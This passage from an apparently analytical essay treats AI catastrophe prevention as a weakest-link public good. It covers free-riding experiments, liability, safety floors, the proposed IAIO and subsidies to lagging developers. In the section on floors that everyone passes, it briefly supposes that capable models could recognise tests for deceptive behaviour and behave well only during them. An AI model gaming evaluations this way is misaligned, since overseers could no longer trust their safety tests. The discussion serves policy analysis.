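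| Payoff to one player | The other contributes $3.28 | The other contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute $3.28 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Contribute nothing | $3.70 | $0.00 |

In equilibrium, only one player contributes, and each would much rather it were the other. Moving first is now an advantage. The first player contributes nothing, and the second then contributes because doing so earns $0.42 rather than $0.

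Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules in a sequential game, where the second player saw the first one's choice, and a simultaneous game with sealed bids. The sequential results strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules, including that the first mover free-rides in the best-shot game. With sealed bids, the players' choices only partly matched the predictions.

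Sealed bids are harder because when neither player knows who will contribute, both may wait. The small table also has an equilibrium in which each player contributes only 11% of the time, and nobody contributes in 79% of the rounds.

Later experiments measured how often this free-riding happens. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had 126 students play one of three two-person games with nearly the same predicted outcome, in which one player pays for everything. In the last five of 14 rounds, that outcome occurred in 61% of the best-shot games, 17% of the sequential games where contributions added up, and 1% of the simultaneous ones. When contributions add up, a second player who chips in makes the result fairer and the public good larger, but under the best-shot rule the smaller contribution is lost, so fairness gives the second player little reason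 to contribute.

A player who could free-ride may also end up paying. Prasnikar and Roth repeated the best-shot experiment in 1992 with players who kept the same role for all ten rounds. When players knew that their opponents had the same payoffs, the first mover never contributed in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player usually still paid $3.28, but more than half the time it was the first mover, who could have let the other player pay. Governments know even less about what AI protection is worth to one another, and a government that wants to free-ride could understate how much it values that protection.

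A lone provider also contributes too little. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's game, the player who pays ignores the benefit to the other and contributes only $3.28, which gives the pair a combined gain of $4.12. A contribution of $6.50 would give them $6.70.

A protective AI project could get no funding at all. Suppose it costs 30 and would be worth 20 to each of five governments. It is worth 100 altogether, but none would pay for it alone. If it were worth 40 to one of them, that government would pay and the other four would benefit without paying. Governments could share the cost of a single project, but their contributions would then add up, and each could still hope that the others would cover its share.

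Free-riding could also lower the chance of protection when one leader is backed. In the five-developer example, the backed leader has a 50% chance of protecting everyone, and the other four developers' protective work adds eight percentage points. Those points would be lost if the four dropped that work because the leader looked likely to succeed. Some might continue, because when the leader has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt still has half the value it would have had alone.

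### Fines, liability and a standard of care

Varian compares these voluntary outcomes with those that would maximize A and B's total payoff. Under the best-shot rule, A would provide about 3.5 units instead of 3, raising the chance of safety from 75% to 78%. Under the weakest-link rule, each would provide about 2.2 units instead of 1, raising the chance from 50% to 68%. The gap is larger under the weakest-link rule because B's low interest in safety limits how much A provides voluntarily.

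B would not agree to this, because its payoff would fall from 1 to about 0.6, while A's would rise from 7 to 8.8. Inspection alone can't get B to 2.2 units, so either A would have to pay B to accept the higher standard or a law would have to require it.

A court could make a negligent developer pay, but the effect on effort depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, one person pays for the other's losses whenever the system fails, however careful the payer was. The other person is fully compensated, so has no reason to make any effort. This does no harm under the best-shot rule, where only one person needs to contribute, but it is disastrous under the weakest-link rule, where safety depends on whoever makes the least effort.

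Varian's solution for the weakest-link rule is a negligence standard. The court sets a level of due care, and only someone who falls below it has to pay the other's losses. If the court chooses 2.2 units of effort and A complies, B does best to comply too, because more effort would add nothing and less would make B liable for A's loss of 16. Other equilibria remain, but the standard gives everyone an obvious level of effort to expect.

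For AI, this favours a safety floor with specific requirements, backed by liability for developers who fall below it. A developer that met the floor would owe nothing even if a catastrophe followed. The threat of liability is also limited by what a developer can pay. A company worth a few hundred billion dollars can't compensate the world for a global catastrophe, and there may be no court left to order payment. Penalties would therefore have to apply when a developer misses a precaution, before any disaster.

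When one provider can do the whole job, Varian recommends fining whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply if they fail, by an amount equal to the others' losses. A reward of the same size for success gives a company the same incentive to make an effort, and it would be less strange than fining the company for failing to save everyone. A government could offer the reward as a prize or a guaranteed purchase.

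### When developers compete for a prize

All these games leave out competition between the players, which AI developers care about a great deal. An AI company that skips a precaution may overtake a rival, whereas stag hunters gain nothing by letting one another down.

Suppose two developers play the stag-hunt game with an added prize, where the less careful one takes a lead worth 1.5 from the other.

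| Payoff to one developer | The rival chooses 2 | The rival chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Choose 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because choosing 1 is better whatever the rival does, and both developers end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Seeing that the rival complies no longer helps, because a developer gains 0.5 by cheating on a careful rival.

While the lead is worth less than 1, the original trust problem remains and inspection can solve it, but once the lead is worth more than that, someone has to punish cheating. With a lead worth 1.5, a penalty above 0.5 makes mutual care an equilibrium again, though mutual carelessness is still one too. Only a penalty above 2.5 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

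Whether voluntary AI standards can hold depends on how developers weigh a lead against the risk of a catastrophe that would also hurt them. Even in a race, developers may partly match a rival's restraint. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab slowed down, the other two also slowed, but by much less. Communication may not help. Carlsson and colleagues found that pledges greatly benefited their own players, but they mention another experiment in which two groups competed and communication within the groups made the overall outcome worse.

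Under the best-shot rule, a prize can have the opposite effect and end free-riding. Suppose the provider in the $3.28 game also wins a prize, and each player has an equal chance of winning it if both contribute. Once the prize is worth more than $6.56, both will pay. The second contribution would be wasted in that game, but when success is uncertain it provides another attempt in case the first fails. Similarly, the first developer to build an AI capable of a decisive defensive action might gain enough money or power to make funding the project alone worthwhile, so several might try.

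But the market mostly rewards capable AI, whether or not it protects anyone. Companies can already have good reasons to spend heavily on more powerful models, but much weaker reasons to pay for a safety technique that rivals could copy. If several companies race to build the decisive system, each has a reason to cut the precautions that the weakest-link rule makes important.

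## How a minimum safety standard works and where it fails

A safety floor is supposed to stop developers from cutting precautions to get ahead of competitors. Whoever writes one has to decide which developers it covers, what they must do, who checks that they do it, what happens to a developer that falls short, and how the rule will apply to developers in other countries. A mistake on any of these can leave the least safe developer as dangerous as before.

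### The parts of a floor

Regulators can define a standard's scope by computing power, revenue or capability. Computing power is the easiest to check in advance, because a developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss models trained that way.

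A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a state laboratory or a well-funded start-up with no revenue. A capability threshold comes closest to what regulators worry about, but someone has to build and test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and by then a thief could have copied it.

A safety floor can require a result or a procedure. The floor in the five-developer example required a result, because it capped each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 10%. No regulator can measure that chance well enough to enforce the cap, so real floors require procedures, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft and reporting incidents. A developer can follow all of these and still be dangerous if they are the wrong procedures.

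A developer can vouch for itself, hire an auditor or submit to a government inspector. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared the agency's inspections to a lift company's. He thought a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be so credible.

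A developer that doesn't meet the standard might have to pay a fine or lose its licence to train or sell models. Losing the licence can hurt the developer far more.

Governments have little authority over developers abroad, but they control access to their own markets. The European Union's privacy law is the standard example. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted its rules to keep their access to European customers, and that the law influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries.

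### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an international system based on market access. States would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries and other jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction would regulate its own companies. The system would cover only civilian AI, so it would exclude anything built under a state's direct authority for the military or intelligence services.

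To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the international minimum standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, already assesses countries in a similar way, reviewing their laws and grading them on 11 practical outcomes.

Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards, in which each country issues three kinds of licence:

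- Models trained with more than a set number of operations, perhaps 10²⁴, would need a licence. The developer would describe the model, the data and the hardware before starting, the developer or outside evaluators would assess the risks, and regulators could check that the training run really used the declared hardware.
- Companies that train large models would need one too, and would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have complied in the past.
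- Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence that bars them from serving unlicensed companies or projects. They would have to account for their chips and report customers who train frontier models.

The licence for data centres closes an obvious gap, because a developer that ignored the other rules would struggle to find anywhere to train.

Certified countries would then refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, if any of that AI came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A country that stayed outside would lose customers and might eventually lose the means to build competitive models.

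Trade bans usually suffer from free-riding because every country wants the violator punished but would prefer that another country give up the trade. The stronger version of the proposal makes imposing the bans a condition of certification, so a country that dropped them would risk its own certificate. Countries would then punish violators by default and need political effort to be lenient.

This version is harder to launch because countries have to commit to more at the start. It could also unravel, since each departure shrinks the remaining market and the next country then loses less by leaving. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of one key state could set off a cascade.

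Certifying countries keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories. Someone who understands a frontier model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build it, and rival governments know this. Under the IAIO, American officials would inspect American developers, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. Small countries without inspectors of their own could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them. But a government that badly wants its companies to win may inspect them leniently, and an outsider who examines only the regulator could easily miss this.

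Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects but those with a trade component do much better.

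Officials can inspect an aeroplane where it lands, but software crosses borders over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a car. The ban on exports therefore looks more practical than the ban on imports, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The United States already restricts exports. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces these controls from advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 to the models themselves. By June 2026, foreigners needed a licence to use one company's more specialised model, with exemptions for certain trusted partners and the company's own foreign employees.

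The United States is also the main obstacle to an IAIO. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of its delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of their proposal, suggests that a few major players could start without the rest. Britain similarly wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A coalition without the United States could still close some large markets to careless developers, but most of the leading developers would be outside it.

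### The floors at the end of 2026

The floors that governments and companies have built are much smaller. The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply above a computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

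| | EU AI Act | RAISE Act | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in scope | For the strictest duties, models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and models above 10²⁶ operations | Six signatories | Companies that join |
| What it requires | Model evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | A published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Internal controls that each company puts in place | Tests before release, incident reports |
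| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | A state office | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Outside auditors that the body certifies |
| What happens on failure | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No legal penalty | Undecided |
| Reach abroad | Any developer that puts a model on the EU market | Any covered developer whose model operates in New York | None | None, unless foreign companies join |

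These floors require developers to look for dangers and report them, which may or may not lead to safer models. None of them caps a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, so the 27-percentage-point gain in the five-developer example is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

Penalties are much larger in the EU than in New York. New York's $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company the law covers. In the EU, a company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a $1.5 billion penalty, and the Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market. If a few weeks' lead over a rival is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, only the EU penalties could outweigh that gain.

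State laws also face a federal challenge. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI rules and restricted some federal funding for states that do not follow a national framework (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order can't overturn a state law by itself, but a lawsuit or an act of Congress could. Both the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which relies on audits, face this risk.

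So far the Accord consists mostly of deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies' controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. If each company writes its own internal standards, as the wording suggests, the least careful signatory can write the weakest standards and still pass its audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

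The American government also has a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the government finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. An unpublished standard loses one of the main benefits of a safety floor, because developers can't all meet a requirement they have to guess.

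*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that in September the three companies hoped to launch their Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They model it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. But American law makes nearly every firm that sells securities to the public join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Without a law requiring membership, a developer that dislikes the standards can stay out.

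Customers might supply some of the missing pressure. Certified timber, for instance, can sell for more than ordinary timber because some buyers care how the seller harvested it. Buyers of AI will probably pay for a model that is reliable in their own business, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, since everyone would share the benefit.

The plan has also raised concerns about competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told AI companies that asking for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Competition law limits how strict an industry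 standard can be. Competitors can share a testing method at little legal risk, but agreeing to delay their products is what the law exists to prevent.

### Developers that a floor misses

A minimum safety standard that doesn't reach the least careful developer has no benefit under the strict weakest-link rule, because that developer alone determines overall safety. When each developer has its own chance of failure, the standard still helps, but less than if it covered everyone.

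Suppose 100 small developers, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, join the original five, and the floor doesn't cover developers that small. With only the original five, the chance of a safe outcome was 39% without the floor and 66% with it. The small developers lower those figures to 24% and 40%. The floor still improves the chance by the same proportion, but the small developers, who look harmless individually, together cancel nearly all the safety it added.

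Regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction gives them more developers to inspect. Reports from data centres would help catch a developer that splits one large training run among several providers so that each part looks small.

Military projects are a larger gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions for defence or national security across its sample, most clearly in the EU AI Act. Governments often regulate the exempt systems through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule exists. Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first because private companies build most of the leading models and arms control is slow. That order is sensible, but it offers no protection from a careless military project in the meantime. They also warn that states behind the frontier may have the strongest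 incentives to cut corners.

A developer may also move to a country without a floor. If E, the least careful of the five, moves and keeps its own risk at 40%, the total risk is 44%, which is still slightly lower than with no floor. But once E is outside its regulator's reach, it may drop precautions it used to take. If its risk rises above about 47%, the total risk is higher than it would have been without the floor.

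Trade access is the main way to keep developers from moving to uncertified countries. A developer that earns $10 billion a year, half of it in certified countries, would give up $5 billion by moving, so it would stay even if compliance cost $1 billion. The threat of losing access means little to a project that doesn't need foreign customers, such as one funded by a government. FATF has the same difficulty. AMLP Forum's *FATF issues call to action with respect to the high risk jurisdictions* reports that FATF still urges countermeasures against Iran and warns about North Korea, though both have been on its blacklist for years without meeting its demands.

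Money-laundering rules can do a lot of good even with two countries outside them, but under the strict weakest-link rule, an AI safety floor might do no good if one of the holdouts could build a catastrophic system. The ban on selling chips to such countries matters much more than the ban on buying their products, because it might keep them from building the system even if nothing persuades them to regulate it.

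Open-weight models create a different problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and strip out its safeguards. If testers discover a danger, nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can switch its model off.

A floor can therefore control an open-weight model only before its release. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, so Trager and colleagues want rules in place before and during training. They would also make a developer's licence depend partly on how it shares its models. This could prevent future dangerous releases but can't undo earlier ones. If a single user could cause a catastrophe with a published model, one such release defeats the floor's purpose, and punishing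 the developer afterwards won't help. If the model is too weak for that, perhaps because open-weight models trail the best ones, publishing it only adds some risk.

### Floors that everyone passes

A floor can cover every developer and still achieve nothing if it requires only what the least safe developer already does. Such a floor is easy to agree on because nobody has to change. In the five-developer example, capping each developer's risk at 40% leaves the world's chance of a safe outcome at 39%. Lowering the cap to 20% raises that chance to 52%, which is about half the gain from a 10% cap. A weak first version can therefore be worth having if regulators have the power to tighten it and inspectors are already in place.

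A weak standard can increase the overall risk, however, because careful developers may treat the legal minimum as all that anyone expects of them. If A and B relaxed from a risk of 5% to the permitted 10%, the chance of a safe outcome would be 59%, still well above the 39% with no floor. But if the cap were 20% and all five developers ended up at the limit, the chance would be only 33%. With all five at the limit, the cap must be below about 17% to improve on having no floor. One remedy is to make each developer publish its own safety plan, as New York does, so that a company that does more than the minimum can't quietly cut back.

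*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two further common failures, drawing on research about certification in other fields. Sometimes an organisation earns the certificate without really adopting the practice behind it, and sometimes the programme doesn't achieve its goal. Inspectors can deal with the first problem by watching what a developer does instead of reading its paperwork. Under the weakest-link rule, they should start with the developers they trust least.

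Inspection does not help with the shared flaw described earlier, an official test that misses something important. For example, capable models might learn to recognise a test for deceptive behaviour and behave well during it. This is the only failure inside a floor that can be fatal under the weakest-link rule even with full coverage and perfect compliance.

Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certificates on requirements that will stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical requirements as AI changes. Ethics training would do little to fix a test that models can fool. Incident reports are more promising, because regulators can learn from a failure at one company that the same method is failing everywhere, provided the first failure is small enough to survive.

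Someone then has to update the standard quickly, which Trager and colleagues consider essential. A national regulator may manage that within weeks, but an international body may need many governments to agree first, so rapid updates will be harder the more countries the standard covers.

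## Helping the developers whose safety is weakest

A safety floor forces the least careful developer to improve. A more careful company or government could pay for the improvement instead. Under the weakest-link rule, this may protect the donor better than putting the same effort into its own safety, because halving E's risk in the five-developer example reduces everyone's risk far more than halving A's. But E competes with A and might use the help to overtake it.

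### Paying for someone else's precautions

The argument for this kind of help comes from research on foreign aid. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, ask when a rich country that cares only about its own welfare should give money to a poor one. Under the best-shot rule, it should give nothing and spend the money directly on the public good. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift can leave both countries better off, because the poor country's contribution rises with its income and sets the level of the public good for both.

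A single disease can involve both rules. Jayaraman and Kanbur suggest that a rich country should develop a vaccine itself and share it freely, but help poor countries run their vaccination programmes, because the worldwide level of infection depends on places where vaccination is weakest.

Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, turned the weakest-link case into an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand. Two players shared 10 francs of play money unequally. Each kept some and put the rest into a project of their own, and the smaller project determined the public benefit for both. Before choosing, a player could give some money to the other. If the rich player started with 8.25 francs and the poor one with 1.75, the best outcomes with and without a gift were:

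| | Smaller project | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Rich player gives 3 francs | 3 | 27 | 25 |

Without a gift, the poor player could afford only a project of 1, so the rich player also built only 1 and kept 7.25 francs. After a gift of 3 francs, both could build a project of 3. The rich player then kept only 2.25 francs but had a much higher payoff.

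The donor gains less when the two players are closer in wealth. With a split of 6.25 and 3.75, the best gift was 1 franc, which raised the rich player's payoff only from 25 to 27. In the theory behind the experiment, each player wants to spend a share *a* of their wealth on the public good, and a gift benefits the donor only if the recipient has less than a ÷ (1 + a) of the two players' combined wealth. The experiment set *a* at two-thirds, so the limit was 40%.

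The two players in the model want the same things and differ only in wealth. The model therefore applies to a small AI developer that would like better security but can't afford it, but not to a rich developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, because extra money would not change what that developer wants to buy.

Governments pay to strengthen one another's weak defenses against shared threats. Between 2000 and 2002, according to Lei and colleagues, the United States gave about $793 million a year to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, Britain gave $337 million and Japan gave $161 million. Compassion presumably explains part of this, but the donors also had an interest in stopping the virus from spreading.

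Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Western governments helped pay for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors and pressed for the most dangerous ones to close. In 1995 Ukraine agreed with the G7 and the European Commission to close the Chernobyl plant by 2000, and its last reactor shut down in December 2000. These aims partly conflict, because a government can more easily justify keeping a reactor open once someone has paid to make it safer. Helping a careless AI developer could similarly sustain a project that might otherwise have failed.

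A donor also won't pay more than it would cost to shield itself. On the square island that Brooks describes, a resident who has fortified his own coast can complete his protection with an inner dyke one side long, while a dyke along his neighbour's coast would be two sides long. He would therefore pay at most half the cost of the neighbour's dyke. An AI company or government that could shield itself cheaply from a rival's failures would be similarly reluctant to fund that rival's safety.

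When several donors could help, each would prefer that another pay. The laggard may also put off precautions it could afford, hoping that a worried rival will fund them.

### Money or help in kind

Help in kind means contributing directly to the recipient's part of the public good, for example by sending vaccines or security engineers instead of money. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares help in kind with money in a game where countries first decide what to give and then what to contribute to the public good. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the public good, giving money can be better for one without being worse for the other.

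Help in kind often has the same effect as money. Suppose a careful developer pays for three security engineers whom the laggard would have hired anyway. The laggard saves three salaries and can spend them on training a larger model. Help in kind differs from money only if it exceeds what the recipient would have bought for itself. In the theory that Lei and colleagues tested, this happens when the recipient has less than about 14% of the combined wealth. The donor then pays for both projects and the recipient adds nothing.

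The form of the gift mattered in the experiment, although in theory it should not have, since the poor players had 17.5% or 37.5% of the total. The table gives the average size of the smaller project over the last 20 of 30 rounds, when the players had learned the game. The theory predicted 3 in every case.

| Starting split | Gifts of money | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
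| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

When the players were very unequal, poor players who received money tended to keep too much of it. Help in kind made this harder. When the players were more equal, help in kind left more projects with mismatched spending, and anything one player spent above the other's level was wasted. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind, even when money would have worked better.

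Each condition had only 10 to 18 pairs of students, so the evidence is modest, but it supports the common-sense view that a donor should give a badly lagging developer tools and people rather than cash. If the developer is nearly as careful as the donor, the bigger risk may be that the donor funds the wrong thing, because the developer knows its own gaps better.

A donor can also give money for a stated purpose. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that this requires an effective contract that penalizes the recipient for spending the money on something else, and that donors who care about a recipient find it hard to impose such penalties. A self-interested donor has much the same difficulty under the weakest-link rule. If it stops funding a careless laggard's security team, its own safety falls too, and the laggard knows this.

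Making precautions cheaper could also help. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) studies contributors who don't know one another's costs, and finds that lowering the likely costs of even one of them benefits everyone. An automated test that replaces months of expert work would lower costs for any developer that used it.

### When the recipient is a competitor

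Countries that vaccinate their people are not racing one another to do it. The model by Jensen and colleagues, in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, adds the race. If Xₚ is the amount it spends on performance and Xₛ the amount it spends on safety, then

- performance: p = B × Xₚ^β
- safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B measures how well the developer turns computing power into performance, and A measures how well it turns computing power into safety. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety grow as spending rises. The exponent θ measures the tradeoff between safety and performance. A θ of zero means there is no tradeoff, higher values mean a steeper one, and negative values mean that higher performance makes a system safer.

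As before, s is the odds against a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is s ÷ (1 + s). A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

Suppose a front-runner has a performance of 4 and safety odds of 19 to 1, while a laggard, behind in both respects, has a performance of 2 and odds of 4 to 1. The front-runner wins two-thirds of the time and is safe 95% of the time. The laggard wins one-third of the time and is safe 80% of the time. The model's two risk rules, weakest-link with independent risks and winner-only, then give:

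- independent risks: P(safe) = 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%
- winner-only: P(safe) = ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.80 = 90%

The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and the others receive nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every developer loses d. Developers also pay for their computing power. Each developer therefore wants to avoid a disaster, but also wants to win.

The effect of extra resources depends on θ. Take a developer with A = 10, B = 1 and both α and β at 0.5, so that quadrupling computing power doubles output. Its computing power for each purpose rises from 4 units to 16.

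| Tradeoff (θ) | Chance of no disaster with 4 + 4 units | With 16 + 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 71.4% |

At θ = 2, quadrupling the developer's resources makes it more dangerous, even though it still spends half of them on safety. The turning point is θ = α ÷ β, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues find that when all developers are identical and pay the same price for computing power, lower prices make everyone safer if θ is below this same threshold, and higher prices do if θ is above it.

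### Whom to subsidise

A subsidy to one developer also changes what its rivals do. Jensen and colleagues mostly compare two developers and give one of them computing power at half price. The table shows which of the two should get this subsidy if one must. In some cases, subsidizing neither would be safer still.

| Situation | Independent risks | Winner-only |
|---|---|---|
| One is more productive, mild tradeoff | The less productive one | The more productive one |
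| One is more productive, steep tradeoff | The more productive one | The more productive one |
| One believes safety is far harder to achieve | Depends on the other values | The more worried one |
| One has more to lose from a disaster, mild tradeoff | The one with less to lose | Usually the one with less to lose |

When risks are independent and the tradeoff is mild, the main danger is that a developer falls so far behind that it starts cutting corners. When the tradeoff is steep, narrowing the gap between the two developers intensifies the race, whereas subsidizing the more productive one widens its lead and gives it room to take more care. If the tradeoff is steeper still, the safest policy in their example is no subsidy.

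In the last row, the subsidy should go to the developer with less to lose from a disaster, even though the other developer has more reason to be careful. If the more careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival has to work harder to keep up and cuts its precautions, and the careful developer may be unable to make up the difference. If the less careful developer gets it, that developer can relax a little, and its rival will not give up much safety to catch it. With a steeper tradeoff, the better choice depends on the other values. The argument also assumes that both developers want to win. A developer that cared only about safety could take the subsidy without putting its rival under pressure.

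If a huge subsidy makes one developer's computing power ever cheaper, the chance of a disaster may rise at first, but it eventually falls towards zero under both rules. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about speed and spend heavily on safety. This depends on the prize staying the same size. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might keep spending on performance even after its rivals could no longer compete. The result is of little use to a government that can afford only a moderate subsidy, which may fall in the range where risk rises.

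Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically but did not prove them. They had a computer adjust each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer had reason to change, and they accepted a claim if it held for every set of values they tried.

They also have no measurement of θ, on which much of the advice depends. They think a significant tradeoff is probably more likely, but they also give a counterexample in which people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but is unsafe. θ may differ between kinds of danger. Customers will punish a company whose model gives unreliable answers, which lowers θ for reliability, but they may not notice whether the company has secured the model against theft.

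### Help that raises only safety

The subsidy in this model is cheap computing power, which the recipient can use however it likes. A donor that wants to help a competitor would do better to offer something useful only for safety. The same front-runner and laggard show how much this matters:

| Effect of the help | Independent risks | Winner-only |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| Laggard's safety rises from 80% to 90% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
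| Laggard's performance doubles, its safety stays at 80% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Both, and the front-runner drops from 95% to 85% to stay ahead | 76.5% | 87.5% |

In the last row, the front-runner's reaction cancels almost all of the benefit when risks are independent. Under the winner-only rule, it leaves the world worse off than if the weakest developers had received no help.

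Even help meant purely for safety can increase performance. Take the developer with 4 units of computing power each for safety and performance and a θ of 1, which has a 9% chance of causing a disaster. A donor gives it tools that double A, its productivity at safety work. If it changes nothing else, its risk falls to about 5%. But if it uses the gain to move 3 of its 4 safety units to performance, its risk rises to about 12%. A donor should therefore combine the gift with a safety floor, or at least check that the recipient keeps devoting as much of its own computing power to safety.

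The best safety work to share with these developers is the kind that Blomquist and colleagues consider easy to separate from capability, such as testing tools and incident plans. A developer can share these without making them less useful to itself. But using them takes skilled people, and an expert who spends a month helping at a rival's laboratory is unavailable to their own during that time. Developers with less capable AI may also be unable to use some of the best methods, because certain safety measures need advanced AI to work.

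Evaluation tools are probably the safest help to share, but a test of what a model can do also gives its developer a target to train towards. Security help mostly protects what the recipient already has. It also makes it harder for a third party to steal the recipient's model and run it with no precautions, but the helper may have to reveal how it defends its own systems. Incident reports take little effort to send, but a competitor can learn from them what a company is building. Alignment research is the riskiest to share, because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions usually makes it a better product too.

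Developers and governments mostly share evaluation tools and test results. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. The Standards Authority that the two companies are planning with Google would add incident reports to what developers share.

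This is useful, but it falls short of helping the weakest link. Free software doesn't help a developer that doesn't run it, and the companies that test one another's models already do safety work. Export controls could also hinder a company that wanted to send engineers to a careless foreign developer. Blomquist and colleagues cite the American orders of January 2025 as part of a shift towards restricting the transfer of AI technology, and governments are unlikely to make an exception for help that might also improve a rival country's models.

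### Paying a rival to leave the race

A leader could also offer a laggard some of its technology in return for dropping out of the race. Stafford and Trager studied this bargain in 2022, using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and in return can get help with civilian nuclear power. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the finding, the leader has a reason to make such an offer as long as the two are not too close in capability.

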